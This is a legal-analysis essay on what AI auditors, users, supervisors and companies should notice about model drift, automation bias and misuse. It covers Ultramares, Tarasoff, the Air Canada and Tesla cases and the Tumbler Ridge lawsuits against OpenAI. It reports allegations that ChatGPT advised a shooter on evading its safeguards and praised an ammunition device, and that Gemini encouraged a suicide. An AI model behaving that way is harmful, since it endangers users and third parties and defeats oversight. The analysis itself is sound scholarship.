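Courts have had far longer to decide what financial auditors should notice. In the 1890s, the manager of an English cotton mill exaggerated its stocks of cotton and yarn for several years, and the auditors accepted his figures. The Court of Appeal held in *Kingston Cotton Mill* (1896) that the auditors were not liable. Lord Justice Lopes wrote that an auditor "is a watchdog not a bloodhound", in a passage reproduced in Going Concern's *#TBT*. Auditors who took reasonable care could rely on the company's trusted employees.

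The Supreme Court of Canada later applied this standard to the auditors in a case where a cashier's thefts went undetected for nearly six years. It held that, without grounds for suspicion, the auditors did not have to compare the details of the daily bank deposit slips with the cash book.

By that standard, an AI auditor could accept a supplier's statement that the model has not changed, unless something looked wrong, such as a sudden jump in monthly selection rates. But Lopes was thinking about whether employees were honest. An honest supplier that rents its model may not know that the model has changed, so testing the model would be safer than asking about it.

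New York's highest court decided how far an auditor is liable to people who did not hire it. In February 1924 the accountants Touche, Niven & Co. certified that a rubber importer, Fred Stern & Co., had been worth about $1.07 million at the end of 1923. The importer was in fact insolvent. An employee had added $706,843 of fake sales to its ledger after a junior accountant had finished the page. The auditors had sampled about 200 invoices but did not claim that the sample included any of the 17 fake ones. Ultramares, a finance company, relied on the certificate when it lent Stern money, and it lost much of what it lent.

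Chief Judge Cardozo (1931), in *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche*, agreed that a jury could find the audit negligent, but held that the auditors did not owe Ultramares a duty of care, because a small slip could otherwise make them liable "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". The auditors knew that Stern would show their certificate to lenders, and had supplied 32 copies, but nobody had mentioned Ultramares to them.

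They could still be liable to Ultramares for fraud if they had certified the accounts without any genuine belief in them, and the court ordered a new trial on that claim. Cardozo thought a jury might find that the auditors had become suspicious and "closed their eyes to the obvious". He accepted that sampling was probably adequate for ordinary entries, but the late addition to the ledger needed its own check. Likewise, an AI auditor who hears of a new model in March should include decisions from after the change in the sample. An auditor who certified a tool on random scores without disclosing that fact might struggle to show any genuine belief in the result.

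Courts have since disagreed about which readers of an audit report the law should protect. In a case reproduced in *B. Economic Harm*, a Massachusetts court held that the law does not protect every reader an auditor could foresee. Under New York's later version of the test, courts consider whether the auditor knew that a particular party would rely on the report for a particular purpose, and whether the auditor's conduct showed that it understood this.

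If the screening tool's supplier hires an auditor, and the auditor sends its report to the employer and answers the employer's questions, the employer might have a claim against the auditor in New York. An employer that merely downloads the report probably would not. The rejected applicant has a further problem because she did not rely on the audit, so her better claim is against the employer or the supplier. Patients might have a stronger claim against an auditor of the hospital's X-ray tool, because Cardozo distinguished careless words from dangerous products that injure people, and such an audit has elements of both.

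### Should an auditor have to warn that a result has expired?

The certificate in *Ultramares* was wrong from the start, because the company was already insolvent at the end of 1923, the date the certificate covered. The case can look like one about expiry because the last loans came in December 1924. An audit of a rented model, by contrast, can be right in January and out of date in March.

American auditing standards do not generally require a financial auditor to keep investigating after issuing a report. But if the auditor later learns of facts that existed when the report was issued and would have changed it, the auditor must take steps to stop people relying on it. That rule would cover an AI auditor who discovers in May that the January test used the wrong model, but not one who discovers that the model was replaced in March, because the replacement had not yet happened in January.

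There is a case for asking more of AI auditors than of financial auditors. Lenders know that a company's finances change after the balance sheet date, but someone who reads a bias audit sees the same product name in July as in January and has no obvious reason to suspect that the system has changed. The easiest precaution is to print the model version, settings and test date on the report, with a warning that the result may not apply after a change. This takes almost no effort, so under Judge Hand's formula an auditor would have little excuse for leaving it out. New York requires employers to publish the audit's date and the source of its data, but not the model version.

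An auditor who actually learns of a change should also have to tell the client. When Google redirected its Gemini model in October, an auditor who had tested the old model and read the changelog could have warned every affected client in one email. Limiting this duty to clients and to the year after the audit would avoid most of the open-ended liability that worried Cardozo.

A duty to monitor continuously is harder to justify. A cheap outside test can flag that a model has changed but cannot show whether it has become biased, so somebody would have to pay for a new audit after each alarm. The auditor may also lose access to the tool when the job ends, and some providers' contracts restrict benchmarking. The supplier and the employer can both run the cheap test themselves. An auditor paid for one test in January should not be liable for failing to detect a change in March.

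An auditor that sells a seal "valid for twelve months" has promised more than a test on one day. It should either monitor the model for those twelve months or take the phrase off the seal.

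## What users should notice

Unlike auditors, who choose what to test, most users see only the outputs they happen to receive. Users of AI systems fall into three broad groups. Consumers ask a chatbot a question or receive a decision about themselves. Professionals, such as radiologists and recruiters, use a tool's output in their own work. Supervisors have the job of watching an automated system and stepping in when it goes wrong.

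| User | What they see | What they can compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer | One decision, or a few answers | What they already know, or another source if they look for one |
| Professional | Many outputs in one field | Their own judgement, and sometimes how cases turn out |
| Supervisor | The system's actions as they happen | The task itself, such as the road ahead |

Users rarely see how an earlier version handled the same inputs, which makes drift hard to recognise. Suppose a consumer asks a chatbot five questions a week and its error rate rises from 2 to 4 per cent. By the formula used earlier for wrongful rejections, the consumer would need about 1,140 answers from each period to detect the rise. Collecting them would take more than four years per period, and the consumer would have to check every answer.

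A rejected job applicant has even less evidence. Even if she knew that the screening tool had wrongly rejected her, such a mistake would be only twice as likely after the same rise in errors as before it. If she had started with a 10 per cent suspicion that the tool had drifted, that knowledge should raise it to about 18 per cent.

A recruiter who rereads 50 rejections a day sees enough cases within a month to detect drift, but she has to keep a count. It is more realistic to ask whether users should notice an individual error.

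### How often people catch errors

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that users may overlook signs of error or believe the system's judgement is better than their own.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments in which 1,372 people solved logic puzzles whose most tempting answer is wrong. The researchers secretly set a chatbot to give correct answers to some puzzles and confident wrong answers to others. Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*, gives the figures for the first experiment. People working alone solved about 46 per cent of the puzzles. People with the chatbot solved 71 per cent when it was right and 31 per cent when it was wrong. When people consulted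 the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed its answer about 80 per cent of the time. Access to the chatbot also made people more confident, even when it misled them.

In the third experiment, some participants received 20 cents for a correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42 per cent of the wrong advice, while the others rejected 20 per cent. Consumers seldom get such feedback. Money doesn't solve the problem. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment in which people with a chatbot that was usually wrong got 9 per cent of questions right. Paying them raised this to 16 per cent, still well below the 27 per cent people got right without AI.

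These results don't settle what the law should expect of users, because a reasonable person can be more careful than the average one. The puzzles were also designed to mislead. But if most people follow a confident wrong answer, a company has little reason to assume that its customers will catch its chatbot's mistakes.

Professionals know more, but they can also be misled. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms for signs of cancer. The radiologists saw ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

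| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

This resembles drift, because the tool earned the readers' trust before it began to fail. However, the researchers invented the suggestions, and a real tool might make fewer mistakes or less plausible ones.

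Training in the use of AI may not be enough. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that included judging AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. Doctors given error-free suggestions scored 84.9 per cent, while those given wrong suggestions in three of the cases scored 73.3 per cent.

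The trial probably overstates automation bias, because a doctor who ignored every wrong suggestion would still have lacked the good advice that the other group received in those three cases. A simulated study of 223 health professionals is more informative because it measured accuracy without AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another review, reports that wrong advice reduced the professionals' accuracy significantly below that level. It adds that people defer more when an output is harder to check, and that giving them the system's reasons doesn't reliably help.

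The best counter-evidence is a randomised trial of pathologists in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026). Pathologists made 5,264 assessments with an AI tool's help, and adopting a wrong prediction caused harm, under the study's strict definition, in only 12 (0.2 per cent). But the tool was wrong 120 times, so about one in ten wrong predictions led to harm. If drift raised the tool's error rate from 2.3 to 10 per cent and the pathologists caught the same share of errors, harm would rise to about 1 per cent of assessments.

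*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Differences in the participants may help explain the conflicting results. All four studies without such evidence used experts doing tasks that fitted their work, while many of the other nine used online workers with little reason to care about the answers. A court could therefore fairly expect more of an experienced radiologist reading X-rays than of a customer asking about a refund.

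People who supervise AI agents may run many checks but miss the one that would reveal a problem. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw an agent that wrote software. They ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a silent defect, one that causes no visible failure. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely.

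A better display may not solve this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. Many companies nonetheless depend on people to catch errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 74 per cent of which relied mainly on human evaluation.

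Users may also misjudge what they would notice. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), people who had experienced a particular kind of agent failure rated it as more noticeable than others did. This may be because people know only about the failures they noticed.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" to describe how the person nearest an automated system can absorb the blame when it fails, despite having had little control over it.

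In March 2018 an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman walking her bicycle across the road. The software had failed to classify her correctly. A safety driver sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency, but had been streaming a television show. Uber settled with the victim's family. The driver was charged with negligent homicide, later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Federal accident investigators blamed the driver's distraction, but also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little to prevent complacency.

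In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin connects the driver's distraction with vigilance decrement, in which people get worse at spotting a fault the longer they passively watch a system that nearly always works. Htin argues that a law requiring people to do what they cannot reliably do is "effectively mandating a breach of duty".

The argument is stronger for a driver who is watching the road and reacts a second late than for one who is watching television. Uber could reasonably expect its driver not to watch television. But the company should have known that a bored driver's attention would wander, and it could have checked whether its drivers were looking at the road. When researchers have shown that people in a certain role often miss errors, a careful company should know this and should not treat a supervisor's silence as proof that the system is working.

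Supervisors can do better in the right conditions. Htin would require companies to train them on failures. Htin cites the pilots of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182, who did not notice uneven engine thrust for several minutes before the plane crashed in 2021. Another proposal would make people record their own judgement before they see the system's. A hospital could also use the kind of feedback that helped Shaw and Nave's participants. It could give radiologists old X-rays with some deliberately wrong suggestions, then tell them at once which errors they had missed.

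Reviewers also need enough time and authority. If one recruiter must approve 500 rejections in an eight-hour day, she has 58 seconds for each. At the five minutes a proper review takes in the earlier example, she could do fewer than 100. The employer would learn almost nothing from her signature on the other 400. With agents, the supervisor may also need to intervene before the work is finished. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs alone doesn't reliably catch errors, and that people need to supervise agents while they run.

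Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to do this must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and detect unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
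- stop the system safely

Under Article 26(2), deployers must choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. Both duties fall on companies, so a supervisor who misses an error does not personally breach Article 14. This weakens Htin's objection, although a prosecutor or employer could still blame the supervisor under other rules. The larger weakness is that Article 14 sets no minimum time per decision and no required rate of catching errors. Article 14, like the other high-risk duties, does not apply yet.

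### An airline customer and a Tesla driver

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers could apply within 90 days of buying a ticket. The airline's policy did not allow applications after travel, and the chatbot's answer linked to the page that explained this.

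In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal ruled in the customer's favour. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and had not explained why customers should "double-check" one part of its website against another. The tribunal awarded Moffatt 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

This British Columbia small-claims case doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning is sensible. Moffatt had no reason to look for the correct answer, even though it was one click away. A customer who had already read the bereavement page would have had a weaker case.

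George McGee had much more reason to pay attention. In April 2019 he was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the parked vehicle, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

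In August 2025 a federal jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) explains that McGee had already settled with the victims and was not a defendant. The main criticisms of Tesla's design were that Autopilot worked on roads it was not designed for and that it did too little to keep drivers attentive. Tesla had to pay about $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages.

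Tesla argued that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026 (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed, and in July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment, or at least to limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, or about $128 million (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) listed the appeal as pending in August.

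Moffatt had nothing to compare the chatbot's answer with unless something prompted him to search. McGee could have compared what his car was doing with the road in front of him, and he was responsible for watching the road. The jury still didn't treat his failure to do so as a complete excuse for Tesla. If the verdict stands, it will suggest that a manufacturer should foresee that some drivers will stop paying attention and design its cars accordingly.

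### When complaints give notice

Users who cannot recognise drift can still report that something seems wrong, as they did before OpenAI and Anthropic found several of the faults described earlier. In February 2023 Moffatt emailed Air Canada a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Three days later an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem. From then on, Air Canada had actual knowledge of the fault and could not have claimed otherwise if the chatbot had misled another customer in the same way that March.

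Most complaints are less precise, and many never reach anyone who can investigate them. Under New York's commercial code, an organisation has notice once information reaches the person handling the transaction, or once it would have reached that person if the organisation had used due diligence. Due diligence means having reasonable routines for passing on significant information and following them. The code covers commercial dealings, but the same reasoning would suit a negligence case about drift.

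By that standard, an employer's complaint channel should be open to rejected applicants as well as recruiters. It should record the date, the disputed output and, if the employer can find it, the system version. Somebody with the authority to investigate must read the messages, and the employer should forward signs of a model fault to the supplier. A thumbs-down button helps count unhappy users but won't show what went wrong. A company also shouldn't be able to ignore a clear email because the sender used the wrong form.

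Many vague complaints should together count as a clear sign if they arose independently and there are too many to explain by chance. Suppose wrongly rejected applicants send an employer four vague complaints in a normal month, and drift doubles the number. Even without drift, eight or more would arrive about one month in twenty, so one such month proves little. After three months the employer would have 24 complaints instead of 12. Chance would produce a total that high less than once in 600 such periods, so the employer should have investigated by then. Complaints are still a poor substitute for testing, because reviewing 50 rejections a day would have revealed the same rise in about 23 days.

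Complaints that share a detail can be informative much sooner. If the employer normally gets one complaint about rejected nurses every five months, three in one month would occur by chance about once in 870 months. But an employer that sorts complaints into 50 equally rare topics will see a cluster like this in some topic about every year and a half. It should therefore check the nurses' applications, which might take an afternoon, before concluding that the tool has drifted.

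Repetition can also make a few complaints look like many. If nine of twelve complainants are repeating the same social media post, the employer has only about four independent reports, the same as in a normal month. The post may still deserve an answer if it contains a screenshot and a date.

A lack of complaints is weak evidence that a system is working. Rejected applicants rarely learn why they were rejected, and people who trust a wrong answer have no reason to complain about it.

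## Misuse and the duty to act on warning signs

Unlike people who complain to a company, people who misuse an AI system may warn the company without meaning to, because they type their plans into a service that keeps a record. If staff read that record in time, the company may learn of a danger to people who have never used its product. Courts then have to decide whether the company must tell anyone.

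### How companies detect misuse

Chatbot companies differ in the details, but the process usually goes something like this:

1. A classifier, a program trained on examples of harmful conversations, scores each conversation for violence, fraud and other categories.
2. If a score passes a threshold, the software flags the account.
3. Employees or contractors read some of the flagged conversations.
4. They close the case, warn the user, ban the account or recommend a report to the police.

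The chatbot may also refuse a request on its own, without anyone at the company necessarily hearing about it. A banned user can often open another account.

### Why most flags are false

Take a service with 500 million users, as many as ChatGPT had each week in spring 2025. Suppose that one user in a million is planning a serious attack and reveals it in a conversation. The classifier catches 99 per cent of these people and wrongly flags only one in a thousand of everyone else. The chance that a flagged user is a real attacker is

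P = (s × p) / [s × p + f × (1 − p)]

where p is the share of users who are attackers, s is the share of attackers the classifier catches, and f is the share of innocent users it flags. Suppose also that human reviewers keep 90 per cent of the real cases and dismiss 99 per cent of the false ones. All these rates are invented.

| Stage | Attackers | Innocent users | Share who are attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
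| All users | 500 | about 500 million | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| After the classifier | 495 | about 500,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| After human review | about 446 | about 5,000 | about 1 in 12 |

The classifier is very accurate, yet about 999 of every 1,000 flags are false because innocent users far outnumber guilty ones. Even if it flagged only one innocent user in 10,000, 99 of every 100 flags would be false.

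Judge Hand's formula shows why it matters to review flags before reporting them to the police. Suppose each false report costs $20,000 in police time and distress, and a life is worth $13 million, roughly the figure American transport officials use. Sending every flag to the police would produce about 1,010 false reports for each attacker. These would cost about $20 million, more than the value of a life, so reporting every flag would not be worthwhile even if the police always saved one. Sending only the reviewed cases would produce about 11 false reports for each attacker and cost about $224,000. This is worthwhile if reporting a real attacker has more than about a 2 per cent chance of saving a life. If attackers were ten times rarer, the chance would have to exceed about 17 per cent.

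Repeated flags are stronger evidence than a single flag, but the difference is smaller than it would be if flags were independent. Two independent false flags on the same person would be a one-in-a-million coincidence, whereas a crime novelist might set off the classifier every working day because of what they write.

In *Gavalas v. Google*, a father alleges that Google's Gemini chatbot encouraged his son to take his own life. *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) reports that the complaint alleges 38 flags on the son's account in five weeks, and that Google never restricted the account. So many flags are a good reason for someone to read the conversations, though the number alone doesn't prove that Google should have known the son was in danger.

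### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed two family members at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. The Government of British Columbia (2026) puts the number of wounded at 27.

OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025, about eight months before the shooting, after its systems flagged her conversations, but it did not tell the police. According to Lior, OpenAI said the conversations did not meet its threshold for a report, which required evidence of an immediate risk of severe physical harm to others. She later opened a second account. In the spring after the shooting, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the community that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police.

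OpenAI acknowledges those facts. Other parts of the story come from journalists or from the people suing the company:

| Claim | Who makes it | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|---|
| Staff debated whether to call the police | The *Wall Street Journal* | Confirms that it considered a report |
| The safety team recommended a report, and leaders overruled it | The plaintiffs | Denies that its leaders neglect safety |
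| Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, controlled the decision | The plaintiffs | Calls this "absolutely false" |
| ChatGPT advised her on avoiding its safeguards | *Mother Jones* magazine | Says the plaintiffs quote her chats selectively |
| Updates in autumn 2025 made violent content easier for her to get | The plaintiffs | Disputes this |

The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) reports the denial about Lehane, but that denial does not settle whether the safety team recommended a report. The allegation that the team did so matters more, because it concerns what trained reviewers thought at the time.

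### The lawsuits so far

Families and victims filed seven cases in California in April 2026. On 2 September, teachers, students and a principal who had been at the school filed more, bringing the total to 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. They accuse OpenAI of negligence and of aiding and abetting the shooter.

British Columbia sued OpenAI on 21 September. The province also alleges that OpenAI's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police (Law360, *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*). Its attorney general said the company had refused to share the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

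One of OpenAI's two arguments for ending the California cases concerns only where the trial should happen. In September it argued that the cases belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and many of the records are. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, quotes the company's view that the province's courts are "best suited" to decide questions of local law and policy.

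The second argument is that OpenAI had no legal duty to tell the police. A less redacted version of that motion became public on 7 December, although OpenAI had filed it weeks earlier. The court had not ruled on either argument by 8 December.

On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused OpenAI's request to seal the chat logs entirely. OpenAI had cited a continuing police investigation, British Columbia's privacy law and the Stored Communications Act, an American law on disclosing users' messages. CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) explains that neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy, and that press reports had already revealed many of the conversations. Corley also found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT.

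Corley ordered the plaintiffs to file their complaints publicly on 8 December. She let them remove practical weapon-making instructions and references to other people. The parties still have to settle how much of the full chat logs to seal, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026).

### What did OpenAI know, and what should it have inferred?

In June 2025 OpenAI had actual knowledge of at least some of Van Rootselaar's conversations, because its staff had reviewed them. It is harder to say whether the company knew she was planning an attack. One family claims that OpenAI had "specific knowledge" of long-range planning, according to CBC News' *Family of Tumbler Ridge shooting victim suing OpenAI*. That claim is probably right if the June conversations mentioned a place, a weapon and a date, but it overstates what the company knew if they read like violent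 fiction.

A company can ban someone for breaking its rules without believing that she will hurt anybody, so the ban doesn't settle the question. The alleged recommendation would be much better evidence, because if the people who read the conversations thought the police should see them, OpenAI could hardly argue that no careful reviewer would have recognised the danger.

In a separate case over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman was planning, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That defence is harder to use for Tumbler Ridge, where people reviewed the account and decided to close it.

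OpenAI's reporting threshold requires an immediate risk. That suits someone who says he is loading a gun, but it will usually exclude a person who spends eight months preparing. A company that uses such a threshold should at least follow up on the serious cases that fall below it.

Constructive knowledge matters most for Van Rootselaar's second account. The public record doesn't show when OpenAI discovered the account, or whether it shared an email address, telephone number or device with the first. If a simple comparison would have connected the two, a careful company would probably have made it, and would have treated new violent requests more seriously because of the earlier ban. If she used new details and a new device, OpenAI has a better excuse for missing the connection.

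In its defence, OpenAI says that ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. The safeguards therefore seem to have often worked, but the company's records also contained more than 1,800 signs of trouble. People disagree about whether unread logs count as a company's knowledge, but a company can count refusals by account without anyone reading a conversation. A list of those counts would take minutes to produce, and an account with hundreds of refusals for violence would stand out. However, OpenAI's figures don't show how many refusals came well before the shooting or how common such totals are.

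The dispute about the autumn updates involves both misuse and drift. The plaintiffs say the new versions gave the user violent content more easily. OpenAI replies that she complained about the newer model after several cautious answers and said she would use another company's AI, and that her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90 per cent. This is some evidence that the model had become stricter with her, but weak evidence about the model in general, because one user's annoyance can have many causes. A better test would be to send her earlier requests to both versions many times and count the refusals, which OpenAI can do if it has kept the old version.

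### Does knowledge create a duty to tell anyone?

A person who learns of a danger usually has no legal duty to prevent it. Under the general American rule, nobody has to control another person's conduct, or warn the potential victims, unless they have a special relationship with that person or with a potential victim. A parent has such a relationship with a small child, but a stranger who overhears a threat on a bus does not have one with the people involved.

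California's Supreme Court applied the rule to therapists in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). Prosenjit Poddar, a patient at a university hospital, told his psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman, readily identifiable as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him. Officers held him briefly, found him rational, and let him go after he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her.

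In Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California, the court held that once therapists determine, or by the standards of their profession should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone, they must take reasonable care to protect that person. The duty therefore covers constructive knowledge as well as actual knowledge. The campus police also knew about the threat, but the court held that they owed Tarasoff no duty to warn because they had no special relationship with her or with the patient, Poddar.

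California's legislature narrowed the rule in 1985. A therapist there is now liable only if the patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim, so failing to predict violence no longer creates liability by itself. Reasonable efforts to notify the victim and the police satisfy the duty. Lior counts 29 states that require therapists to warn or protect, 17 that allow them to, and four that have no such rule.

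OpenAI argues that it does not have a psychotherapist's "special duty to warn" when a patient threatens "a readily identifiable person". This argument has considerable merit. A therapist has professional training, meets the patient and takes responsibility for treating them, whereas OpenAI sells a general-purpose service to hundreds of millions of people and has never examined any of them.

It is also unclear whether Van Rootselaar had identified a victim. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county had released a young offender who had threatened to kill a child in his neighbourhood, and within a day he killed a five-year-old boy. The same California court ruled for the county, finding no duty to warn because he had not threatened a particular child.

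The answer to OpenAI's argument is that the reasons behind *Tarasoff* don't depend entirely on psychotherapy. Lior argues that the duty can extend to other relationships where one party has special knowledge of a danger and some responsibility for the person who poses it. OpenAI collected what Van Rootselaar confided, assigned people to assess it and controlled her access to the service. A company can call the police even when it doesn't know a potential victim's name and so can't warn them.

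Still, the campus police in *Tarasoff* knew about the threat and had detained Poddar. If that did not create a special relationship, it is hard to see why reading someone's conversations would. On the public facts, OpenAI has the stronger argument under existing California law, though a court could reasonably extend that law.

The plaintiffs could also argue that OpenAI had a duty because ChatGPT increased the danger. American courts are more willing to find a duty when the defendant's own conduct did so. If ChatGPT helped the shooter prepare, OpenAI would be in a worse legal position than a bystander. According to CP24, *Mother Jones* reported that the chatbot called a 3D-printed ammunition device "super cute" and later advised the shooter on improving it. Corley's ruling also treats as a central issue how ChatGPT answered someone who said she was a minor with mental health problems. The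 plaintiffs would have to prove that such answers made the attack more likely or more deadly.

Even if OpenAI had a duty to report her, the plaintiffs would need to show that a report in June 2025 would probably have prevented a shooting the following February. The police might have searched her home and taken any guns, or they might have spoken to her once and closed the file.

### Privacy and false reports

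Lior discusses several objections to such a duty. Even trained therapists predict violence badly, and a company's reviewers may know less than they do. People also often talk about violence online, so a company worried about lawsuits might report thousands of users who were only angry or writing stories. An armed police visit can be dangerous in itself, especially for someone in a mental health crisis.

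The privacy objection is that a chatbot company holds the private conversations of millions of people, while a therapist may see a few dozen patients. If the law required the company to search them all, the government could gain access to conversations that it could not have searched itself. In the United States, this might violate the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches.

People may also stop asking for help if they think a chatbot will report them. There is some evidence of this from therapy. In *Doing Their Duty* (2014), Griffin Edwards compared American states before and after they adopted duties to warn, and estimated that mandatory duties increased homicides by about 5 per cent. He suggests that patients avoid treatment or that therapists avoid dangerous patients. The comparison can't rule out every other cause of a change in murder rates, and a chatbot is a poor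 substitute for treatment, but the result should make legislators cautious.

Lior replies that the duty should cover only conversations that a classifier has already flagged, and companies could keep the rest inaccessible. The arithmetic above supports also requiring a person to review the case before any report. This narrow duty would cover Van Rootselaar's first account without requiring OpenAI to read everyone's chats.

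Lior also points out that existing confidentiality rules are weaker for chatbots than for therapists, so a report would break fewer promises. Many users still expect privacy, so a company should tell them plainly when it will contact the police.

A duty that depends on flags could encourage companies to stop flagging. Lior expects courts to reject wilful blindness as an excuse when there is clear evidence that serious harm is already happening. That approach probably wouldn't cover a company that never built a good classifier because it was too expensive, so courts would still need to decide under negligence law what a careful company would have installed.

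Legislators could set the reporting threshold in advance. The Government of British Columbia (2026) wants Canada-wide standards with clear reporting thresholds for all AI companies. A sensible statute would define how serious and how specific a threat must be, without requiring that the attack be imminent. It would also protect companies from lawsuits over honest mistakes, whether they reported a threat or not.

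### How online platforms handle knowledge

Websites that store other people's material have faced a similar problem for decades. The EU's Digital Services Act (2022) exempts a hosting service from liability for illegal material that its users store there if it doesn't actually know about the material. To be exempt from damages claims, it must also be unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent. Once it has such knowledge, it must act quickly to remove the material or block access.

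Article 8 of that Act forbids EU countries to impose a general duty on services to monitor what users store or to look for signs of illegal activity. Under Article 7, a service doesn't lose the exemption merely because it searches voluntarily and in good faith, which partly removes the incentive not to look.

The EU's Court of Justice explained the knowledge test in *L'Oréal v. eBay* (2011), under an earlier law with nearly the same wording. Sellers on eBay were offering counterfeit L'Oréal products and samples not meant for sale. The court held that eBay would lose the exemption if it knew of facts from which a "diligent economic operator" should have realised the offers were unlawful, and then failed to act promptly. Such facts could come from eBay's own investigations or from a complaint. An imprecise complaint would not automatically give eBay that knowledge, but a national court had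 to take it into account. The standard is close to "reason to know" in American negligence law.

American copyright law has a similar rule. A website operator can lose its protection from liability if it ignores "red flags", meaning facts that make infringement apparent. In *Viacom v. YouTube* (2012), a federal appeals court held that the operator must have been aware of facts that would make a specific infringement obvious to a reasonable person. YouTube's staff had estimated that 75 to 80 per cent of its streams contained copyrighted material. The court found that this general knowledge was not enough by itself, but sent the case back partly because of emails about particular clips. It also held that wilful blindness to specific infringements can count as knowledge.

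By analogy, OpenAI's general awareness that some of its users plan violence would not be a red flag, but a reviewed account containing descriptions of shootings might be. However, these rules mainly require a company to remove something. Deleting a pirated film ends the infringement on that website, but banning a dangerous person does not make them less dangerous. Under the platform model, OpenAI could say it had done everything required once it closed the account.

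Article 18 of the Digital Services Act requires a hosting service to promptly tell the authorities if it becomes aware of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety. The duty extends to crimes that are only "likely to take place", so the danger need not be immediate. American law similarly requires online services to report child sexual abuse material they know about, but not to search for it.

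| Rule | Knowledge that counts | General duty to search? | Required action |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Tarasoff* (1976) | Therapist determines, or should determine, that a patient is dangerous | No, but must use professional judgement | Protect the victim |
| Digital Services Act, Article 6 | Actual knowledge or, for damages, awareness of facts that make illegality apparent | No | Remove the material, to keep the exemption |
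| Digital Services Act, Article 18 | Information that raises a suspicion of a life-threatening crime | No | Tell the authorities |
| US copyright law | Actual knowledge, or red flags about a specific item | No | Remove the item, to keep the protection |

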